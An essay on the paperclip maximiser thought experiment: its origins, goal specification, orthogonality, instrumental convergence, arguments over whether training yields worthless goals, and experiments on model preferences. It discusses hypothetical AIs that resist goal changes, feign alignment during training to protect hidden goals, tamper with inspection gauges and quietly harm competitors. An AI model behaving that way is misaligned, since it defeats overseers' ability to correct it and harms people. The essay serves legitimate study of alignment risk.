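# The paperclip maximiser: whether an AI would want something worthless, and how bad that would be

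## The paperclip maximiser and three positions on it

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, however many it already has. Writers on the future of AI have used the example since 2003, and it has become the standard illustration of an AI goal with no value. They usually use it to argue that a machine could be far more capable than any person and still want something no person would think worth wanting.

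People disagree about whether an AI could realistically come to have a goal as empty as making paperclips, and about how bad the result would be if one did and got its way. These two disagreements are easy to confuse, because someone who says they aren't worried about paperclip maximisers may think that such an AI is unlikely or that the result wouldn't be very bad.

### What Bostrom wrote in 2003

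The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page paper on superintelligence. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The paper mentions paperclips only twice, both times briefly.

Paperclips first appear in Bostrom's list of ways a superintelligence might differ from a person. He observes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no wish to revolt. It could also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Bostrom uses both examples to warn against expecting an artificial mind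 to have human motives.

Some pages later, Bostrom returns to paperclips as an example of a risk. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the resulting superintelligence might turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He also describes a subtler failure, a false utopia that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

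Bostrom argues that a paperclip maximiser would resist a change of goal because an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If it were offered an alteration that would make it love music instead, it would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips, and refuse. He restricts the argument to agents with an explicit goal structure and one identifiable top goal, and he grants that humans may not have these. He saw the argument as a reason for hope, since an AI that starts out friendly would not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, but the same reasoning implies that an AI with a worthless goal would keep that goal. Bostrom ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, since it could help against other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

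### The goal as a utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry he edited with others on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the function for this case. The score is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols,

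U = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N

where N is the number of paperclips that ever exist and each t is the number of seconds that one of them lasts. The AI cannot know the future, so it ranks actions by their expected score: it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results.

Suppose the AI has a stock of wire and two uses for it. Action A makes one million ordinary clips that last ten years each before they rust away, which comes to 10 million clip-years. Under action B the AI sells half the wire to pay for a protective coating and makes 500,000 clips that last a hundred years each, or 50 million clip-years. The coating is new, however, and the AI puts the chance that it works at 60 per cent; if it fails, the clips crumble at once and add nothing. The expected score of B is therefore 0.6 × 50 million, or 30 million clip-years, and the AI chooses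 B. (Turning years into seconds multiplies both scores by about 31.6 million and leaves the ranking alone.)

Suppose the coating process would also poison a nearby town's water. B would still score 30 million, because the sum has no term for the townspeople, and the AI would still choose B. If the AI expected the town to find out, with a three in four chance of shutting the plant before it made any clips, B's score would fall to 7.5 million. The AI would then choose A and spare the town's water, but only because it expected A to produce more paperclips.

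The AI values paperclips linearly, so the billionth clip adds as much to its score as the first, unlike most things humans want. It would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of two billion clips to a certain thousand, if all of them lasted equally long. The AI doesn't have to calculate perfectly. Yudkowsky requires only that, when it has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

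### Goals, means and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Paperclips are the maximiser's only final goal. Wire, money, electricity and the goodwill of its owners are instrumental, and it would give up any that stopped helping it make paperclips. An agent that learns will constantly revise its instrumental goals, so a paperclip maximiser may look flexible, even open-minded, about everything except paperclips.

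The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) gave it that name in *The Superintelligent Will* because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point on the graph. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. The thesis allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent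 agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physically possible machines. Both versions concern which agents are possible, so one can accept either and still think that no engineer will ever build a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom does hold that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate claim and needs its own support.

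Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. All five would be useful to an AI that wanted to compute the digits of pi, and to one that wanted paperclips. A modest goal might not limit what an AI seeks. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps acquiring resources to recount them, because each check slightly raises its confidence that there are 32 and nothing else it could do has a higher expected score. The thesis supports predictions about what such agents would seek, but not about their particular plans, and Bostrom adds that the presence of powerful rivals would complicate even the predictions about what they would seek.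 The thesis also explains why an AI that wants something as harmless as paperclips could be dangerous, since it would want matter and energy that people need.

### An order taken literally, or an accident of training

In two different stories, an AI ends up wanting paperclips. In the better-known one, somebody asks for them. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter about Bostrom in a 2025 book, tells this version, in which an AI is given the task of improving a paperclip factory's output. The AI follows its instructions literally, and the fault lies in the instructions.

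In the other story, developers train an AI for some sensible purpose unrelated to paperclips, but the training leaves it wanting something else that happened to go along with success during training. When the AI later has the power to get what it wants in the form that takes the fewest resources, that form turns out to be some tiny molecular pattern, perhaps shaped a little like a paperclip. This AI is a squiggle maximiser. Researchers call the mistaken instruction a failure of outer alignment, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. They call the accident of training a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the AI internally developed a goal other than the one people gave it.

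How likely the outcome seems depends heavily on which story is told. A reasonable objection to the factory story is that no company would give unlimited power to a machine with a single silly instruction. That objection does not apply to the squiggle maximiser, whose developers gave a sensible instruction and got something else. The likelihood of that story depends instead on how training shapes goals, which is partly a question for experiment. The choice of story matters very little to the question of value, since it is hard to see why a galaxy of office paperclips would be better or worse than a galaxy of molecular squiggles.

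People disagree about which story came first and who told it. On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists, about hostile AIs that would have no admirable qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer and presumably wrote it some months before. He cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody with the paperclips. The revision history of LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* page shows that editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, then Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list.

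In 2023 the entry was also renamed *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A historical note says that many people had taken the example to be about an AI told to make paperclips, whereas the intended lesson was about inner alignment. An early version of the note stated this as fact, but an editor later reworded it to report what Yudkowsky "has since stated".

The change was fair, because the 2003 texts do not establish the point. Yudkowsky does not explain in his sentence how the AI got its goal. Bostrom blames programmers for a mistake in designing a goal system, which is closer to the outer failure, but nobody in his passage orders any paperclips. The factory order was added in later versions. Yudkowsky knows best what he meant, but readers who learned the example from Bostrom did not misunderstand it by missing a lesson that Bostrom had not included. It seems better to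 treat the paperclip maximiser and the squiggle maximiser as separate ideas with a common origin. LessWrong now has an entry for each, and its definition of the paperclip maximiser covers an AI that wants paperclips for any reason.

### A zero point for other goals

People also use the paperclip maximiser as the bottom of a scale for comparing other goals an AI might have. Paperclips suit this role because, as LessWrong puts it, they carry "little apparent danger or emotional load", unlike curing cancer or winning wars. To place another goal on the scale, people imagine the world that a very powerful AI would create if it pursued only that goal, and ask how much better that world would be than one full of paperclips.

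Goals that sound kind can do badly on this test. The LessWrong entry describes an AI that aims to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and ends up covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Nobody in that galaxy would have to be happy, so the goal ranks at the bottom with paperclips. An AI that wanted only to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising everyone who might get it, and one that wanted only to settle a mathematical conjecture might convert all available matter into computers.

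Other cases fall in between. In *Losing the Future*, published on the website for their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible for ever. They would regard this as a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself would rank it very high, but neither they nor Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it equivalent to a future of paperclips.

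Calling a universe full of paperclips the "bottom" is imprecise, because a universe full of suffering would be worse. The paperclips are closer to zero than to a minimum, and that zero applies only to the paperclips themselves. A maximiser would presumably think, and it might build other machines that think. If any of them had experiences, the value of the whole universe would depend on what those experiences were like. Anyone who values the paperclip universe at zero is assuming that there are no such experiences or that they don't count.

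### The three positions

One view, held by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that AIs with goals as empty as making paperclips are a realistic prospect and that the outcome would be terrible. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they fear a future in which machines harvest the energy of the stars "and nobody and nothing is happy about this".

Many people take a more relaxed view. They think a paperclip maximiser would be terrible but that no real AI is likely to be one. In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that they feel humans should be glad for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do, and don't believe an AI would choose anything as uninteresting as paperclips. Christiano disagreed, and thought an AI might as easily resemble an automated PepsiCo as a child.

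The remaining position is that paperclip maximisers are realistic and not especially bad. A commenter on Christiano's essay held this view. They preferred not to become paperclips, but found some comfort in the permanent mark humanity would have left on the universe.

Two other writers hold views close to the commenter's, though not identical to it. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, calls the outcome plainly catastrophic for humanity but suspects that a civilisation of paperclip-making machines might be a rich one, with science, exploration and perhaps art. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to Christiano on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that paperclip maximisers could be conscious and take satisfaction in their work. Both writers question whether the machines would be worthless, even if the paperclips are.

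Good evidence that training can leave an AI with an arbitrary goal should trouble anyone who thinks the maximiser is unrealistic, and good evidence that it can't should reassure Yudkowsky and Soares. Neither would change the commenter's mind much, because the commenter already accepts that such an AI could exist and disputes only how much would be lost.

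## How an AI could come to have a worthless goal

Nobody would set out to build an AI with a worthless goal, so anyone who expects one has to explain where the goal would come from. There are three main explanations. People might write down a goal and get an AI that pursues it literally. Developers might train an AI on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and end up with an AI whose goal is the proxy or something stranger. Or companies might keep buying and copying whichever AIs earn the most money, until the AIs in use care only about earning it. The common objections to paperclip maximisers are much stronger against the first explanation than against the other two.

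### A goal written down literally

In the older picture of AI, programmers would write a machine's final goal in code. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom on why this would be hard. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmers would have to define it, and then define the words in that definition, until they reached arithmetic and the contents of memory registers. Philosophers can't agree on how to define happiness even in other abstract words.

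The programmers would probably write a simplified definition of the goal that seemed close enough. The machine would look for actions that scored well by that definition, and a more capable machine would search further and find stranger ones. Anything the programmers left out would not affect the score. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) compares this with the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he would want to eat.

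Bostrom didn't think it would help if an AI understood what its makers meant, as people often say a truly intelligent machine would. He agreed that it might understand. But if its code gave it the goal of making people happy, by some crude definition, it could know that the programmers had meant something else and still pursue the goal in the code. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the point that an AI that recognises what people really want might follow the objective they gave it instead.

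The writer John David Pressman objects that AIs will probably understand the goals people give them well before they are superintelligent. This matters because the literal route is most plausible if a machine's goal is fixed before the machine can understand people. Developers can now state a goal in plain English and leave a language model to work out what they mean. An AI asked to improve a paperclip factory's output would know that the owners want to sell the paperclips and need living customers to do so. It would still have to care what the owners want, which developers can only try to bring about through training.

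### Training on a proxy

To train a neural network, developers adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, so that its output scores better. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for results. The developers choose the reward and the situations the network practises in, but they don't directly choose the finished network's goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training can give an AI the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developers reward an imperfect proxy for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems trained on people's feedback became better at convincing those people that the answers were right, but no better at getting them right. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI draws the wrong lesson from its training, which can happen even if the reward is perfect. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that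 was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which earned the same reward as collecting the coin while the coin was there.

An agent that runs to the wrong end of a level is very different from a squiggle maximiser. To become one, an AI would need to want something for its own sake, rather than merely have a habit, and to want it without limit. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, and only an open-ended goal gives an AI much reason to acquire a planet's resources. The AI would also need enough power to satisfy its goal in ways that were never available in training. Yudkowsky and Soares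 compare this last step with the human love of ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from the conditions in which human tastes evolved.

Many failures of training would not give an AI a worthless goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that, on a common definition, an AI would count as misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such an AI might look after the universe very well. Evidence that training often produces misaligned AIs is therefore not by itself evidence that it produces AIs with worthless goals.

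### Selection for profit

Christiano thinks that people who expect AIs to want interesting things are comparing them with children. We raise children without knowing what they will choose to do, and we are usually glad for them anyway, so these people imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange AI equivalent of art. Christiano answers that we create corporations too, and he finds it "just as realistic to imagine automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe", doing some strange AI equivalent of maximising profit.

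He considers that this might not be a problem if an automated PepsiCo's pursuit of profit were morally valuable in itself, or if people never built a corporation-like AI to get useful work done. He thinks neither is obvious, and on the second he points to the world around us, where corporations already do a great deal of the work. He also allows that the AI might want, instead of profit itself, some "inscrutable lost-purpose analog of profit", presumably a goal that once helped a company earn money and has outlived its use.

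Christiano then says that neither comparison is "remotely accurate". He thinks whether we should be happy about an AI flourishing is a complicated question about AI and morality that a crude analogy can't answer. The comparison with children gives no real grounds for confidence, because the comparison with an automated PepsiCo is equally good and supports the opposite conclusion. The PepsiCo example doesn't show that an AI with a corporate goal is likely.

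An AI with a worthless goal is likely only if some process would produce one, and commerce could be that process. Companies buy the AIs that make them money, and developers copy and extend the ones that sell. Companies replace an AI that turns down profitable but pointless work with one that accepts it. Each buyer wants only a slightly higher return, and nobody has to want an AI that cares only about profit. After many rounds of this selection, the AIs in use might all behave as if only profit mattered, and some might come to want it for its own sake.

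Heylighen expects the same commercial pressure to have a much milder result. He argues that technologies spread because they satisfy their users, so the market favours AIs that are submissive and even sycophantic over AIs with ambitions of their own. This seems right for an assistant that answers to the person using it. But when an AI works for a company, the people it has to please may be the shareholders, and it can please them by raising profits. Heylighen also describes chatbots that confirmed users' unhealthy beliefs and made them more extreme, so even an AI that pleases its users may not help them.

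Christiano adds that people might not notice they had built an AI with a worthless goal. Developers will be able to optimise AIs to seem sympathetic, so an AI with a corporation's goals could be much better than humans at seeming human. Anyone who warned against giving it control of the universe might look like a moral monster.

### Why paperclips are hard to specify

"Paperclip" is a clear enough word in an office, but a very powerful machine would need a more exact definition. Petersen asks whether staples would count, or C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long, clips that would snap at the first use, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks whether something would still be a paperclip if it could never clip paper because the machine had turned all the paper and people into paperclips. If a paperclip must have a realistic chance of being useful, the maximiser has to keep some paper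 and some office workers, which makes it much less threatening.

Showing the machine a sample wouldn't answer these questions, because a sample doesn't show whether other objects must match its shape, its history or the dust on its surface. In an online discussion, one participant instead proposed defining a paperclip as a wire 10 centimetres long and 1 millimetre thick, made of 99.8 per cent iron and 0.2 per cent carbon, and bent into half-circles at three stated points. Another suggested collecting a million paperclips, picking out the 10,000 most alike and accepting only objects that fell within their range. Both definitions exclude many real paperclips, but they might be good enough for a maximiser, which doesn't need to make every kind.

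A harder problem is that the machine has to connect the recipe's terms, wire, iron and length, to its own model of the world. A machine that does science will sooner or later replace that model. Suppose the goal refers to iron atoms in a certain arrangement, and the machine adopts a new physics in which atoms are only rough descriptions of something more basic. Nothing in the new model corresponds exactly to what the machine was counting. It needs a rule for translating the old goal into the new terms, and several rules might classify every paperclip on Earth the same way but lead the machine to do different things with a star. The programmers would have to supply, before they knew the new physics, a definition that survived such changes.

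Petersen sees grounds for hope in these difficulties. If nobody can write out a complex final goal in full, the AI will have to learn the details. But learning seems to need a standard of correctness. If the AI corrects its paperclip goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it changes the goal without any standard, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks coherence can serve as the standard without being a further goal. The AI would look for the version of its goal that best fitted its beliefs, plans and other aims, and would be willing to revise any of them.

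An AI would depend on its future self to carry out its plans, so it would need its goals to fit with that future self's goals. Software can be copied and split, so the AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that it would also see no sharp line between itself and the human designers whose aims it had inherited, so it would work out why people wanted paperclips and make useful ones. There would also be no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, and an AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

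Petersen gives this a probability of about 30 per cent. The weakest step in his argument is probably the one from future copies to past designers. Humans know that natural selection shaped their desires to favour reproduction, but most don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible. An AI could likewise understand its designers' intentions without adopting them. Petersen also concedes that his argument fails for goals too simple to need learning. He thinks we would still be in serious trouble if someone could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, and if maximising the number of such paperclips were enough of a goal for a superintelligence.

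Paperclips are hard to specify, which is a serious objection to the literal route. Programmers who tried to write down "maximise paperclips" would probably get a machine that pursued something else, and perhaps one that didn't work. The objection is much weaker against the proxy route, where the goal comes out of training and nobody has to define it. One participant in the online discussion thought paperclips would be harder to specify than human values, but still agreed that an AI that filled the universe with some arbitrary thing would be easier to build than a friendly one. If the AI's understanding of physics changed, it might switch from pursuing one pattern to pursuing another, but there is no reason to expect the new pattern to be any better.

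Selection for profit is also fairly safe from this objection, since a market rewards whatever earns money and doesn't require a definition. An account balance is easy to measure, but it means something only while there are banks and customers. An AI that outlasted them would have to attach its goal to something else, which is one way it could arrive at Christiano's lost-purpose version of profit.

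### From possible goals to likely ones

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible. Judging which are likely requires a claim about how training produces one goal rather than another.

The simplest argument is based on counting. An AI could do well in training with any of a huge number of goals, and people would welcome very few of them, so training will probably produce a goal they wouldn't welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares reason somewhat like this in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of their book. They write that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of those goals would have bad results if the AI pursued them hard.

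In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a narrower version of the counting argument, which the researcher Joe Carlsmith had given as a reason to expect scheming. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning would also imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic, so their objection applies to any argument of this form.

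Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^430,100,828

Researchers trained the network on only 992 of the pairs. There are 19,999^99,999,008 assignments of answers to pairs that fit this training data perfectly. Almost all of them give nonsense for the other pairs, and the share that gets even half of the test questions right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If every assignment were equally likely, the network would fail on almost every new sum. In practice, such networks learn to add pairs of numbers they haven't seen.

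Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that scored almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new examples. They did this by rewarding the networks for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Many of these networks lay close to one that ordinary training had found, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Ordinary training somehow avoids the bad networks, even though there are so many of them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument misuses the principle of indifference, the rule of giving all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" will give every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming would emerge spontaneously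 at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and many more settings of those numbers produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. Someone who counts settings will therefore correctly predict that the network learns to add, but could still expect it to acquire the wrong goal, because the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers intended. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) supports this worry. A shortcut that works on most training examples can be simpler for a network to represent than the intended objective, so training may settle on the shortcut even when the data as a whole favour the intended behaviour.

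If how likely a goal is depends on how simple it is, it isn't clear that the number of possible goals matters. Some evidence about simplicity is also encouraging. In the coin game, researchers stopped the agent from running to the wrong place by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. Countless bizarre goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

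The coin-collecting agent, however, did not know it was in training. A much more capable AI might know, and might realise that behaving well in training was the best way to protect its goal and gain power later. Almost any goal would then lead to the same good behaviour, so the developers would reward an AI with a worthless goal as much as one with a good goal. Deception requires extra computation, which should make it somewhat less likely, though one critic thought the effect might be tiny. Belrose and Pope have shown that a large number of possible bad goals is not in itself a reason to expect one, but they have not shown that training would give a good goal to an AI that could reason about the training.

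They would also object to the idea that an AI has a goal stored inside it. On their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is our name for a pattern in the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one that a trained classifier considers least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system searched through more and more plans, it would find ones that exploited quirks of the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than plans involving blackmail. This is reassuring about power-seeking, but less so about worthless goals, since the hospital would have stopped treating patients.

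### What an AI learns from human text

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict human writing, and several authors think this makes an arbitrary goal unlikely. In his reply to Christiano, Matthew Barnett argues that human writing is full of ideas about what is worth having, and that these ideas will presumably influence what an AI comes to prefer. He accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but he sees little reason to expect its preferences to be as perverse and random as a wish for more paperclips.

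Barnett and colleagues later added an objection to the comparison between AI training and evolution that the ice cream example relies on. Natural selection can act only on an animal's genome, which doesn't record what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly, and they think it is more like the way a brain learns. A person who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. They also argue that the misbehaviour of AIs so far, such as the antisemitism of the chatbot Grok, looks human rather than alien.

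Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept friendly conversation as good evidence of a friendly goal, because developers train a model until it talks that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally doubt a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The co-worker might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because we have much more experience of why people bring in biscuits than of why an AI is polite.

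Training on human text is a good reason to doubt that an AI would want molecular squiggles, but hardly a reason to doubt that it would want profit, since people often write about profit and many of them want it. An AI could pick up the goal of raising sales from ordinary business documents. That goal would come from humans, but in a machine that cared about nothing else, it would be almost as worthless as making paperclips.

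Pressman starts from the observation that large models tend to learn similar internal representations of the world even when their training differs. Researchers can now translate between different models' representations without any examples of matching items. Pressman takes this as evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of minds, in which two AIs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He seriously doubts that the first AIs with general human-level abilities will be paperclip maximisers.

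He concedes, however, that AIs that understand the world in the same way needn't have the same goal. Engineers could combine a strong language model with a program that searches through possible plans, and give the search a stupid goal. The system would understand the world much as other AIs do and would use that understanding to pursue the stupid goal. Such a system could never have arisen by itself, but engineers could still build it. One reader also passed on a remark that, at OpenAI, repeating a training run with the same data but a different random starting point gives a model with a slightly different personality.

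Pressman tried to calculate the probability of the classic paperclip outcome. He estimated the chance that AI successors would have each of six features, including consciousness, care for one another and a capacity for boredom. He then multiplied the chances that they would lack each one and got about four in ten million. Readers pointed out that multiplying the chances is valid only if the features are independent, which they probably aren't. Another reader noted that an AI could be self-aware, keep learning and avoid repetitive loops, and still want only paperclips. The figure is therefore not the probability that an AI would be a paperclip maximiser.

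Heylighen goes further than Barnett or Pressman and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. He starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could evaluate every possibility in either case. Heylighen argues that living things manage without doing so because their values direct their attention to what matters, and that language models manage because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. He writes that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that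 a plausible next step.

This is probably true of a model that only continues text in a plausible way, but the argument doesn't hold for AIs in general. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and they play far better than any human without examining every sequence, because they are good at choosing which moves to consider. A paperclip maximiser could use human knowledge in the same way, to judge what was relevant to making paperclips. Heylighen also accepts that AIs trained by reinforcement learning exploit loopholes in their rewards, and plausibility to a human reader didn't prevent them from doing so.

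### Whether training would weed out fanatics

The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that training would usually eliminate an AI with one fixed and unlimited goal, even if it could produce one. Developers find good AIs by trial and error, and they delete the ones that cause trouble. In titotal's example, an AI that makes red paint discovers that it can get more by cutting off a security guard's arm. It does very well for a short time, until its owners delete it. An AI that killed everyone could collect an enormous reward, but every smaller massacre would lead to deletion. Training that improves an AI by small steps would have to cross this "deletion valley" to reach the strategy of killing everyone.

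A fanatical AI would also be a worse product. In titotal's example, two AIs are asked for the most appealing colour for a shopfront. The more relaxed one reads the research, runs a few experiments and recommends light green within days, while the fanatical one takes a year to find a shade that is 2 per cent more appealing. When the owners of a paint factory decide to switch from red to blue, the relaxed AI accepts the upgrade, but an AI that wants only red paint has to rebel at once, however poor its chances, and so reveals its fanaticism.

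titotal's argument explicitly assumes that AI abilities will grow fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. It works best against fanatics that act too early. A patient fanatic that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would be harder to catch, but it would have to plan its takeover while doing its job, and a rival AI that only did its job might replace it. titotal also expects training to leave many AIs slightly dishonest, because an AI can benefit from small offences that nobody notices.

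The argument also assumes that people punish bad behaviour, and titotal describes what could happen if they didn't. In one scenario, a company trains an AI to raise its share price and gives no weight to its workers' welfare. The company's competitors then suffer mysterious data breaches. The chief executive realises that the AI is responsible but says nothing, because the shares are soaring.

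## What goals present AI systems show in tests

Researchers can test some of these arguments on existing AI systems. A paperclip maximiser would have a single, arbitrary final goal that no amount of success would satisfy. Experiments have found plenty of misbehaviour in present systems, but most of it is not an early sign of such a goal.

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. The AI might have human-like bad values, and care more about injuries to workers in one country than in another. It might seek reward, and tamper with the gauge so that bent clips pass inspection. It might be incoherent, and buy brass one day only to sell it at a loss the next. Or it might maximise without limit, and keep making clips after the warehouse is full and customers have stopped ordering. All four failures would hurt the company, but only the last resembles a paperclip maximiser.

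### What models choose when asked

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answers to estimate how likely a model was to choose one outcome over the other.

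They then looked for a set of scores that would predict these choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the standard normal curve that turns a difference into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of one half, and a gap as large as the square root in the formula gives about 84 per cent.

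If a model answered at random, no set of scores would predict its choices well. The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

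A paperclip maximiser would have coherent preferences, but so would a very good person, so it matters what the models preferred. Some of their preferences were ugly, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. However, partiality and self-regard are familiar human faults, and the models also discounted future money roughly as people do, along a hyperbolic curve.

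The models' preferences differed from a paperclip maximiser's in their shape as well. To work out rates of exchange, the researchers fitted the score for N units of something with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

which often fitted very well. On this curve, going from one unit to two adds as much as going from a million to two million. An agent that valued paperclips this way would be indifferent between a certain thousand clips and a coin toss between one clip and a million. A paperclip maximiser, which values clips linearly, would rate the coin toss about 500 times higher. The logarithmic curve never quite levels off, so an agent that valued only one thing in this way would still want more of it for ever. But the models valued many things, and with diminishing returns on each, it usually pays to have some of everything.

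Larger models also agreed with one another more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. This convergence between models from different companies as they improved would be surprising if each training run gave its model an arbitrary goal of its own. The result fits Barnett's view that human writing shapes an AI's preferences, though models trained on the same text could also pick up the same odd preference.

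The larger the model, the more it disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but models of all sizes moderately liked outcomes that gave it other kinds of power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, much as Bostrom's argument about goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias and carried over to new questions.

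All of these preferences are answers to hypothetical questions, and the answers had no consequences for anyone. A model that had only learned how people talk about values might answer just as consistently. The experiment makes it more believable that a very capable AI would have stable preferences, but it doesn't suggest that those preferences would be for paperclips.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

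Developers can also make a model's values worse by accident. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow task makes a finished model behave badly on questions that have little to do with that task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, because the model answers some test questions much worse than others.

Researchers tried different training schedules for one narrow task, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the task as well but behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong examples. They also recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow training, and used this to predict how well or badly it would answer afterwards.

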